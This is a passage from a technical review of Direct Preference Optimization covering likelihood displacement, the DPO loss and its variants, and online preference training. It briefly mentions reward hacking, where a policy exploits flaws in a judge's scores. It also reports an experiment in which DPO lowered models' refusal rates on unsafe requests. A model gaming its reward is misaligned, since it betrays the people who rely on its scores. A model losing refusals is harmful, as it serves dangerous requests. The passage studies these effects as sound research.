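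The effect can be large at the level of tokens. Two responses often begin with the same words and diverge at one token, where the choices may have probabilities like those in the table. If the chosen response continues with a token of probability 0.1 and the rejected one with a token of probability 0.6, a modest shift of the two logits makes every other token at that point about a fifth more likely, and so does the same for every response that continues with one of those tokens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observes more generally that DPO works through a softmax, so a change to one output always affects the rest, and that two policies can reduce the loss equally while redistributing probability quite differently. In a real network, the same weights produce all the logits, so training on A and B also moves the logits of related responses directly.

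### The argument from the average log-ratio

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, make the strongest claim of the three. They hold that DPO "indiscriminately" favours unseen responses, and they use this diagnosis to motivate an exploration method of their own, SELM. The argument starts from the responses that the reference model writes. Draw many of them, calculate for each the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and take the average:

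$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The average is therefore zero at the start of training and negative once the two models differ. Zhang and colleagues infer that DPO makes the reference model's responses less likely and so favours other responses.

The equation is correct, but it follows from the definition of the KL divergence and holds for any two distributions, whether or not DPO produced them. The average is also negative for a policy trained with PPO, a model fine-tuned on cookery books, a model with random noise added to its weights, and the ideal policy that RLHF and DPO both aim to find. A negative average therefore doesn't show that a method favours unseen responses, because every method that changes the model at all produces one.

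The average can also be negative when no unseen response has gained probability. In policy P, C and D have the same probabilities as under the reference model. A contributes $0.4 \times \log(0.6/0.4) = 0.1622$ to the average, B contributes $0.3 \times \log(0.1/0.3) = -0.3296$, and C and D contribute nothing. The total is −0.167, and all of the negative part comes from B, the rejected response, which is supposed to become less likely. Training with separate logits reaches the policy (0.66, 0.11, 0.16, 0.08) at the same loss. Its average is −0.179, lower than that of P, although C and D have both lost more than a fifth of their probability.

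This happens because a logarithm falls more when a probability decreases than it rises when the probability increases by the same amount. Halving a probability lowers its logarithm by 0.69, while raising it by half adds only 0.41. If the reference model gives every response some probability, the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's averages exactly 1 over the reference model's responses, because other responses gain whatever probability some lose. The average log-ratio therefore falls below zero whenever the trained model's probabilities move away from the reference model's.

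*From r to Q* (2024) had already used the identity, more carefully than Zhang and colleagues, to explain why chosen responses often become less likely during DPO training. It points out that a negative average doesn't require the chosen responses to become less likely, since the average covers everything the reference model might write. However, developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen responses before DPO, and the paper assumes that the resulting reference model matches the distribution of those responses. The average over reference samples is then also an average over chosen responses, so chosen responses must become less likely on average. The paper concludes that DPO makes all the data less likely "in favor of extrapolated responses".

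With the assumption in place, the argument is sound for the distribution of chosen responses as a whole. But a data set holds only a few draws from that distribution, and training could raise the probability of every one of them while the average over the rest falls. The average also doesn't justify the step to "extrapolated responses", as P illustrates, and fine-tuning never makes the reference model a perfect copy of the distribution. Later writers have dropped these qualifications. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) presents the KL argument as showing that DPO "inevitably lowers" the likelihood of the chosen response. That is not true in general, since a chosen response's probability can rise, for example from 0.4 to 0.66.

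A weaker version of the claim holds for rare responses. A language model has so many possible responses that no single one accounts for much of its output. If nearly all the responses that the reference model typically writes have become less likely, the missing probability must have gone to responses that it seldom writes. But this describes any policy that has moved far from its starting point, good or bad. It also doesn't depend on which responses are in the preference data, since the reference model's typical responses may or may not be labelled. SELM's exploration term pushes the same average further down, so a negative average can hardly be a defect in itself.

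### Good and bad unseen responses

The complaint is partly right. With separate logits, each step multiplies the probabilities of C and D by the same factor, even if C is excellent and D is dreadful, so DPO is indiscriminate in that sense. But the factor can be below 1 as well as above it, so it is wrong to say that DPO favours unseen responses.

The DPO loss has no term that distinguishes good unseen responses from bad ones. Suppose that A is better than B by a reward of 0.15, as P and Q both imply, and that C and D are each worse than A by 1. Measured from A, the average reward is −0.345 for the reference model, −0.315 for P and −0.93 for Q, so P is slightly better than the reference model and Q is much worse. Now suppose instead that C is as good as A, and that D is better than A by 0.41, enough to win 60% of comparisons between them. The average rewards are then about 0 for the reference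 model, 0.03 for P and 0.37 for Q, and at beta 0.1 Q is the best possible policy. The DPO loss is 0.621 for both policies in both cases.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) defends the movement of probability away from the reference model on similar grounds. The preferred responses in a typical data set are often close to what the reference model already writes most. If the preferences reward many different qualities at once, such as style, helpfulness and safety, learning them should flatten the reference model's peaks and spread probability more widely. On this view, the chosen responses near those peaks become less likely as an integral part of learning those qualities. The argument depends on the preferences carrying information that is spread more evenly than the reference model's distribution, which the paper hypothesizes is typical of general instruction-following. By this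 argument, a fall in the probability of the chosen responses is a poor sign of failure, though the argument doesn't show that the probability goes to better responses in any particular run.

Zhang and colleagues similarly concede that a drift towards unfamiliar responses may sometimes turn up outstanding new ones if the model keeps generating responses and getting them labelled. They object that DPO then relies on random sampling to find them, an objection that doesn't depend on the KL argument. The two meanings of "unseen" matter here because sampling will find a response like C, which has no label and a probability of 0.2, within a few attempts, but not one that the policy writes once in a billion.

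Once D appears, a single new label distinguishes P from Q. If a judge compares D with A and prefers A, the loss on the new pair is 0.673 for P and 0.919 for Q. If the judge prefers D, the loss is 0.714 for P and 0.509 for Q.

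## Measuring where the probability goes and restraining it

Policies P and Q have the same DPO loss, but they give the chosen response very different probabilities and generate different text. With little extra compute, a developer can record both the probabilities and samples of the text during training, and see whether probability is moving toward the chosen responses or away from them.

### What to record

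The margin depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can grow while both responses become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. One training run ends at −39 and −54, and another at −45 and −60. The gap between the log-ratios is 17 in both runs, so at beta 0.1 both have a margin of 1.7 and a loss of 0.168. But the chosen response becomes 2.7 times as likely in the first run and about 150 times less likely in the second. Plots of the loss, the margin and the share of correctly ranked pairs would look identical, so developers need to plot the two log-probabilities separately.

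In *ACPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that read images and text, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. The margin of about 27 looks like success, but the paper presents the decline in the chosen reward as a failure of DPO. However, if the rewards are relative to the reference model, a reward of +2 means the chosen responses were still more likely than before training. A plot should therefore show the starting value as well as the peak.

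Some chosen responses gain probability while others lose a great deal, so an average can also be misleading. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) plotted the whole distribution on held-out pairs. The average probability of chosen responses fell there too, so the effect isn't confined to the training data.

A third quantity to record is the combined probability of the two responses. When it falls, other responses must have gained probability. For complete responses, this sum is tiny and depends mostly on the more likely of the two, so it shows whether probability is moving to other responses but almost nothing about which ones gain it. To find that out, a developer has to examine the model's own output. At regular checkpoints, the developer can generate responses to a fixed set of prompts, include the most likely response to each, and have a judge sort them into categories such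 as correct and incorrect. The average log-ratio over these samples also estimates the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model.

### Training on a single pair of words

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the fall in chosen probability "likelihood displacement". By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

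Earlier papers had attributed the fall in probability to long responses, large numbers of pairs or limited model capacity. To rule out the first two, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single random prompt at a time, with one-token responses. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model replies whether it agrees. Before running DPO, they fine-tuned three models on the preferred words. The table gives the largest fall at any point in training, averaged over ten prompts.

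| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Yes, yes (after a space) | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (after a space) | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Yes, yes (after a space) | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, No (after a space) | yes, Yeah |
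| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, Yes (after a space) | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Sure (after a space) | Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. The largest drop was harmless because Llama switched to other spellings of "Yes". The damage came from pairs with similar meanings. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to the harm. The results were similar for models without the initial fine-tuning and for IPO.

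### Why similar responses fall together

With separate logits, a chosen response trained alone always gains probability. Real models don't have separate logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, and each token $z$ has an output vector $u_z$. The logit of the token is the product $u_z \cdot h$. To widen the gap between the chosen token $c$ and the rejected token $r$, training moves $h$ in the direction $d = u_c - u_r$, and this movement changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. If the output vectors stay fixed, the log-probability of a token changes in proportion to

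$$u_z \cdot d \;-\; \sum_k \pi(k)\, u_k \cdot d$$

The first term is the change in the token's own logit, and the second is the probability-weighted average change over all tokens. If the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, $u_c \cdot d$ is small or negative, and other tokens can gain more than the chosen one.

Suppose the vectors for "No" and "Never" differ in only one coordinate, which is −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". Training increases this coordinate of $h$ to favour "No" over "Never". Each unit of increase lowers the logit of "No" by 1, lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.

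| Movement | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.598 |

"Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so training the model away from "Never" moves it towards agreement, past "No" to "Yes", and the loss falls throughout.

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings themselves matter. Razin and colleagues simplify the network by treating every hidden embedding as a free parameter, and derive a score they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). If $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_r$ is the sum for the rejected one, the score is

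$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen responses. To test this, they ranked the pairs in two public preference data sets by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, a data set of chatbot responses, the groups with higher scores always had more displacement. Training on the highest-scoring pairs caused a severe fall, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier paper had proposed as the cause, did not predict the fall. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several research groups blame similarity but measure it differently, and this experiment suggests that the choice of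 measure matters a great deal. The raw score also usually rises with the length of the rejected response.

Yang and colleagues provide separate evidence that shared parameters are responsible. For each held-out pair, they checked whether a small weight change that makes the rejected response more likely also makes the chosen one more likely. It did in 71.4% of pairs, so lowering the probability of the rejected response usually lowers that of the chosen one too. Some pairs in UltraFeedback are nearly or entirely identical. In one, both responses are just the word "Female."

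### A safety experiment that backfired

Razin and colleagues also tried using DPO to make models refuse more unsafe requests. Two models that already refused most such requests each wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The researchers labelled refusals as better than compliance, and when both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the better one. On the training prompts, DPO instead reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

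For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs contained no information about whether to refuse. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, also lowered the refusal rate. Choosing the preferred response in such pairs at random, instead of with the reward model, made little difference, so the reward model's preferences weren't the cause.

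Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when more pairs were kept, the refusal rate fell again. This filtering needs no new labels, but it discards at least 85% of the existing ones. DPO on a different data set, with responses from many models and labels from people, didn't cause displacement.

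These results give mixed support to the common advice to train on the model's own responses. In a small simulation, *3D-Properties* found the least dispersion when both responses in each pair were likely under the initial model. But a model that already behaves fairly well often generates two responses of the same kind, and the refusal experiment shows that training on such pairs can do serious harm.

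### Larger data sets and longer training

The *3D-Properties* simulation had four prompts, each with ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in a comparison. A small neural network initially gave each of the other eight a probability of 0.12. The chosen responses gained probability early in training and lost some of it later, as the rejected ones approached zero and the unseen ones gained. With the mildest starting conditions, the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6. The paper attributes the late decline partly to the tokens and patterns that chosen and rejected responses share. It also cites the unequal slopes of the loss, which explain the decline less well.

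*Rethinking DPO* measured the combined probability in a real model, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, the rejected ones faster, and the logarithm of their combined probability gradually declined. The paper suggests that the responses gaining probability include irrelevant ones, but the combined probability can't show which responses gained. The model was also trained for far more epochs than developers normally use.

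According to *3D-Properties*, the probability disperses randomly over unseen responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* instead describes a "squeezing effect", in which training moves probability from almost every response to the one that was already most likely. Neither description fits the single-word experiments well, because which words gained probability depended on their meaning. Recording the probability of the model's most likely response would show whether squeezing is happening in a given run.

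Whether a fall in a chosen response's probability reverses with more training depends on the setting. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on TL;DR, a data set of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became still less likely in each of the next three. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figure was 35.57%. The Llama model's summaries got worse as training continued, with GPT-4 preferring them to the original model's in 51.8% of cases after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Repeated training on the same pairs can also harm a model in other ways, so the displacement may be as much a symptom of the decline as its cause.

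### When a falling probability is harmless

The probability of chosen responses can fall somewhat without harm, even while the model improves. In Pipano and colleagues' run, many chosen summaries had already lost a lot of probability after one epoch, when the model was still slightly better than the original. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. Open-ended questions have many good answers, so a model loses nothing by replacing one good wording with another.

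*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proves that it can be desirable for every response in the data to become less likely. The proof assumes that both the reward and the policy's logits depend linearly on known features of the responses. In the simplest such case, three responses have qualities of 1, 2 and 3, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and the policy multiplies the quality by a single weight $w$ to get the logit. The only label marks the second response as better than the first. Training raises $w$, and at $w = 1$ the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both labelled responses have become less likely, and the best response, which was not in the comparison, has become twice as likely.

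The same mechanism moved probability from "No" to "Yes". In both cases, training continues past the chosen response in the direction that leads from the rejected response to the chosen one. Displacement moves probability to better responses if quality keeps improving in that direction, and to bad ones otherwise. The proof shows that cases of improvement exist, but how common they are depends on the features a real model has learned.

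The effect of displaced probability also depends on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several reports that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and displaced probability is more likely to land on a wrong one. Training can also do harm when the probability of the chosen responses stays steady. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an added term kept that probability close to its original level, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training data. Developers therefore need to check the model's output whether or not the chosen probability falls.

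### Changing the loss on the existing pairs

The term added in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* is the oldest remedy, ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses alongside DPO. It also prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, though filtering the data raised the refusal rate more. *Rethinking DPO* explains why the strength of the supervised term is hard to set. DPO's push on a chosen response is at most beta and fades as the margin grows, while the supervised push is constant. With beta at 0.1 and a supervised weight of 1, the supervised push is at least ten times as strong. In the small Qwen run, the supervised push drove the chosen responses towards a probability of 1, far from the reference model.

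**Bounding the rejected term.** Bounded-DPO (BDPO), the method *Rethinking DPO* proposes, limits how much training can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In the loss, it replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. Lowering the rejected response's probability therefore adds at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the gap between the log-ratios, and any further increase has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. If the data contain only one pair and the loss never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability. The paper has no such guarantee for many pairs, because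 one pair's loss can rise while the average falls.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, BDPO scored 27.15 against 25.25 for DPO with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, and 74.28 against 72.73 with one of 7 billion. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller model scored 29.95 with BDPO and 27.45 with DPO. BDPO scored higher in all three comparisons, but each configuration had only one run, so chance could account for some of the gains. BDPO also adds a second setting to tune and pushes the model more strongly to imitate the chosen responses. With a single preference pair, its loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1, even if that response was only the better of two poor answers.

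**Shrinking the rejected reward.** DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor slightly below 1, so suppressing the rejected response reduces the loss by less. Yang and colleagues prove that one step of DPO-Shift leaves the chosen response more likely than one step of DPO does whenever the two responses' gradients point in similar directions. However, the margin between the responses usually grows less. With a factor of 0.95, the Llama model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, which means a typical probability per token of 0.22 instead of 0.05.

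The effect on quality is less clear. With Llama 3-8B, three of ten constant factors from 0.5 to 0.95 beat DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and with Qwen 2-7B none did. DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO in a separate comparison at factors near 1, but the judge had the data set's reference answer and instructions to reward closeness to it, which favours a method that stays near the chosen responses. The factor must also stay below 1 for ordinary data, since at 1.05 the Llama model soon produced unreadable text. DPO-Shift also no longer solves the RLHF problem that DPO was derived from, because the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels only when both log-ratios have the same weight.

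**Replacing the KL penalty.** Pipano and colleagues start from the unexpected fact that DPO's loss would be the same if the penalty in the RLHF objective covered only the responses in the data. Under this weaker penalty, if some unseen response has a reward at least as high as every response in the data, the best policy cuts each response in the data to at most 37% of its reference probability. The 37% figure comes from the function behind the KL penalty, $t \log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. This function is smallest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. Pipano and colleagues replace it with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is smallest at $t = 1$, where the policy and the reference model give a response the same probability.

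The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with each log-ratio divided by $t$. This makes beta effectively larger for a response that has lost probability and smaller for one that has gained it. In the TL;DR experiment, chosen responses still became less likely, but by less than under DPO, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first epoch kept falling in the next three. The model also avoided DPO's later collapse. However, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the original model's in only 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% of cases after one, two and four epochs, so it was stable largely because it had barely improved. The small improvement may be partly because Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO. The loss itself may also contribute, because $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t = e$. Once a chosen response is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, making it more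 likely increases the loss.

### Penalising drift on unlabelled samples

Song and colleagues keep the DPO loss and add the KL penalty that DPO left out. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), samples new responses from the current policy during training and uses them to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. The estimate needs only the probabilities of each new response under the two models, not labels or a reward model. Generating these responses takes time that DPO avoids, and the penalty adds another weight to tune.

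The method follows from an analysis of coverage. Song and colleagues say the reference model has global coverage if no policy can make any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference model does. They prove that DPO needs this condition for any guarantee of quality. If the reward model's scores are bounded, the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, so it is enough for the condition to hold for policies within that limit.

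Their counterexample shows how a small error can shift probability to a response that the reference model never gives. Suppose the reference model covers only two responses, and the implicit reward of each is too low by 0.01. At beta 0.1, each response then has $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$ of its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% can go to a third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. This result, like the counterexample from Xu and colleagues, depends on a reference probability of exactly zero. If the reference model gave the third response a probability of $10^{-20}$, that response would add only about 4.2 to the divergence, a penalty of 0.42 at beta 0.1. But real models still can't satisfy global coverage in any useful sense, because a response with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ can become $10^{20}$ times as likely. The local condition can also fail badly, as Song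 and colleagues admit, since a modest average divergence allows very large increases for individual responses.

In summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 49, against 69 for DPO. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 46.4% and 42.2%. These are averages over three runs, so they are better evidence than most results for DPO variants. In chat, HyPO beat DPO on two benchmarks, but on one of them, MT-Bench, it only matched the model that training started from. Song and colleagues also found that HyPO's summaries won less often than PPO's, so the missing penalty probably isn't the only reason RLHF can do better.

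Policies P and Q show how differently the four losses treat a policy that has moved probability away from the pair. The HyPO row uses an illustrative penalty weight of 0.1.

| Loss, with beta at 0.1 | P | Q | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.621 | 0.621 | |
| BDPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.653 | 0.757 | Stronger pull to imitate chosen responses |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.95 | 0.623 | 0.629 | Smaller margins |
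| SquaredPO | 0.531 | 0.0001 | Little room for chosen responses to rise |
| HyPO | 0.634 | 0.798 | Generating text during training |

BDPO and HyPO clearly penalise Q, and DPO-Shift penalises it slightly. SquaredPO gives Q a far lower loss than P, because dividing a log-ratio by a very small $t$ produces a very large margin. SquaredPO must therefore restrain the policy through the way training proceeds. The margin grows quickly once the rejected response loses probability, so the gradient fades before the policy has moved far. Pipano and colleagues say that their condition is necessary to prevent displacement but that they haven't shown it to be sufficient.

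Results for new losses deserve some caution. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that Li (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO and found that none beat the original after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Requiring several models to agree

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method based on pessimism, which means treating uncertain responses as if they were as bad as the evidence allows. PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the same model on each, using a slightly altered DPO loss. It then generates each response with a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the trained models gives it, after a correction for each prompt.

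For example, suppose one model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. Without the correction, the minimums are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05, and rescaling them gives 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. The response on which the models agree gains probability, while each of the other two ends up below the higher of its two original probabilities.

Nobody can compute the rescaling for every possible response, so PEPO draws a response from one of the models and accepts it with a probability that depends on the minimum. In the example, this takes 1.33 attempts on average, because the minimums add up to 0.75. When the models agree less, it takes more attempts, and for long responses the overlap could be very small. Barla and colleagues also offer a faster approximation that works token by token.

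Barla and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of prompts and responses, PEPO needs the data to cover only the policy it is compared with, whereas DPO needs coverage of all policies. Other pessimistic methods have similar guarantees, but they require access to the distribution that produced the responses, or to a policy close to it. Such access is often impossible when the responses came from a company's private model. Barla and colleagues also report that PEPO outperformed DPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion.

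The proof doesn't cover shared parameters. All the add-ons start from the same model, with the same output vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes". If each subset contains pairs that push towards "Yes", the models may all produce the same wrong answer, and taking the minimum won't correct the error. VPO's online form adds an exploration bonus, and its version for fixed data is pessimistic.

### Restraint without search

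All of these methods keep the policy closer to the labelled responses or to the reference model, which limits good changes as well as bad ones. In the example with qualities of 1, 2 and 3, DPO keeps raising the probability of the third response towards 1, because a larger $w$ always lowers the loss. The BDPO loss at $\lambda = 0.5$ is lowest when $w = \log 2$, where the three responses have probabilities of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. BDPO therefore loses much of the improvement if the third response is the best one, but prevents much of the damage if it is a harmful answer that happens to lie in the same direction. The probabilities are the same in both cases, because the only label compares the other two responses.

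## Collecting new comparisons from the model being trained

In the example with qualities of 1, 2 and 3, one comparison involving the third response would show whether DPO was right to make it more likely. A model has to write that response before anyone can compare it with another. In online DPO, the model being trained writes the responses, and it is trained on the labels from each round before it writes the next ones.

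### The online loop

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, analyse a version of online DPO that starts from the reference model with no labelled pairs and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses to it from the current policy.
2. Have a person or a judge model pick the better response.
3. Add the labelled pair to all the pairs collected so far.
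4. Minimise the DPO loss on the whole collection to get the next policy.

Refitting a language model after every label would take too long, so developers collect a batch of pairs from each policy. Xie and colleagues ran only three rounds in their experiments, with two passes through the data in each. Some versions drop the third step and train each round on the newest batch alone. Old pairs can be reused without new labeling, and they keep information about responses that the policy no longer generates.

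With a fixed budget for labels, more rounds mean smaller batches. Frequent updates keep the responses close to what the policy currently writes, but each update relies on noisier evidence. A win rate of 73% has a standard error of 14 percentage points when estimated from ten comparisons and 1.4 points when estimated from a thousand.

### Resetting the reference model

Developers can keep the original reference model throughout or replace it with the latest policy after each round. The choice affects where the loop ends up. Suppose the labels reveal the reward $r$ exactly, and each round finds the best policy for its own reference model. With a fixed reference, every round gives the same policy. With a reset after each round, every round applies the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $K$ rounds

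$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{K\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. This is the best policy for a beta of $\beta/K$. The table returns to the two responses with reference probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, where the second has a reward higher by 0.1, and uses a beta of 1.

| Rounds | Fixed reference | Reset every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.68 and 0.32 |
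| 10 | 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.46 and 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.02 and 0.98 |

After 50 resets, the policy almost always gives the second response, although judges would prefer it in only about 52% of comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives this collapse for a related method that trains on reward differences, and advises against resetting the reference in online DPO for the same reason.

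In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that a static reference model can hold back performance and encourage reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the judge's scores. So they reset the reference at the start of each round, and whenever the gap between the two log-ratios of any pair reaches $1/\beta^{1-c}$, for a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. At beta 0.1 and $c = 0.5$, the limit is about 3.2, so the gap of 4 in the first worked example would trigger a reset.

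A few resets may not do any harm, but they lower the effective beta. Ten rounds with resets at beta 0.1 have the same target policy as one round at beta 0.01. A developer who wants the original target after ten resets would have to start with a beta ten times as large.

### How new labels correct a mistake

Kim, Bai and colleagues describe the correction in terms of how often a response actually beats the responses it is compared with in the data and how often the policy's implicit rewards predict it will. A small training step raises the response's probability if the actual win rate is higher than the predicted one and lowers it if the actual rate is lower, in proportion to the difference. Their derivation treats responses as independent, so in a real network the effects of related responses can outweigh this change.

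Policy Q gives the unlabelled response D a probability of 0.9 and implicitly predicts that D will beat A in 60% of comparisons. If D's true reward is 1 lower than A's, D wins only 27% of them, and training on these labels lowers its probability. The loop soon collects such labels because Q generates D often. About 18 of every 100 pairs drawn from Q compare D with a different response.

A mistake that lowers the probability of a good response can last much longer than one that raises the probability of a bad response. The policy writes the good response less often, so the judge has fewer chances to correct the mistake. A response that the policy writes once in a billion times has only a 0.2% chance of appearing in a million pairs.

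A response that the model never samples gets no preference label. Training on other responses may still change its probability, because the model uses the same weights for all of them, and may even make it likely enough to be sampled. Until then, the data contain no direct evidence that it is better than a bad response with similar features.

### A worst case for passive exploration

Xie and colleagues call this way of searching passive exploration, because the loop finds new responses only through the randomness of sampling from the current policy. Their Proposition 2.1 shows how badly it can fail. For any beta below $\tfrac{1}{8}\log 2 \approx 0.087$, they construct a problem with one prompt and two responses in which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the best policy for up to

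$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, with one pair per round. This is about 32 rounds at beta 0.03 and 134,000 at beta 0.01. The shortfall refers to the RLHF objective, so it includes the KL penalty.

In the construction, a good response has a reward of 1 and an ordinary one has a reward of 1/2. The reference model gives the good response a probability of $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is about 1 in 64 when $\beta$ is 0.03 and 1 in 268,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01. The trained model can be only one of two policies, the reference model or the best policy.

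The loop starts from the reference model, so it will probably draw the ordinary response twice. The margin between a response and itself is zero under every policy, so every policy has a loss of $\log 2$ on this pair, and the label contains no information. The proof assumes that training keeps the reference model in a tie, so the next round starts from the same position. After $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds, the loop has drawn $1/\varepsilon$ responses. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the chance that none of them was the good one is still about 37%.

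Throughout that time, the policy falls well short of the best one. Always giving the good response would earn a reward of 1 and incur a KL penalty of $\beta \log(1/\varepsilon) = 1/8$, leaving 7/8. The reference model earns just over 1/2, so for a small $\beta$ the shortfall is close to 3/8. Larger batches would reduce the number of rounds, but the loop would still need to draw as many responses. Xie and colleagues note that iterative and offline DPO fail in the same way.

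The good response is hard to find because the starting model rarely writes it. Beta determines how rare a response can be and still be worth adopting. The best policy multiplies the odds of the good response by $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, which is about 17 million at beta 0.03, so it gives that response almost every time. With a small beta, the best policy may therefore depend on responses the starting model hardly ever writes.

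At the common beta setting of 0.1, which is outside the stated range, the formula gives fewer than two rounds. However, the effect of beta depends on the size of the rewards. If the good response had a reward 3 higher, enough to win 95% of comparisons, the same argument at beta 0.1 would allow a reference probability of 1 in 1,800 and a delay of about 900 rounds.

Xie and colleagues chose the reference model to produce this worst case. The two responses are also unrelated, whereas in a language model, labels on ordinary responses can make related, better ones more likely. The proposition therefore shows that sampling alone can't guarantee success, but not how often this problem occurs in real models. The exploration bonus Xie and colleagues propose would break the tie in favour of the other policy.

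### Coverage can improve from round to round

Kim, Yun and colleagues argue that once online DPO has found some good responses, it improves its own data without an exploration bonus. Each update brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the comparisons that matter, which makes the next update more accurate.

They prove this for policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)\big)$$

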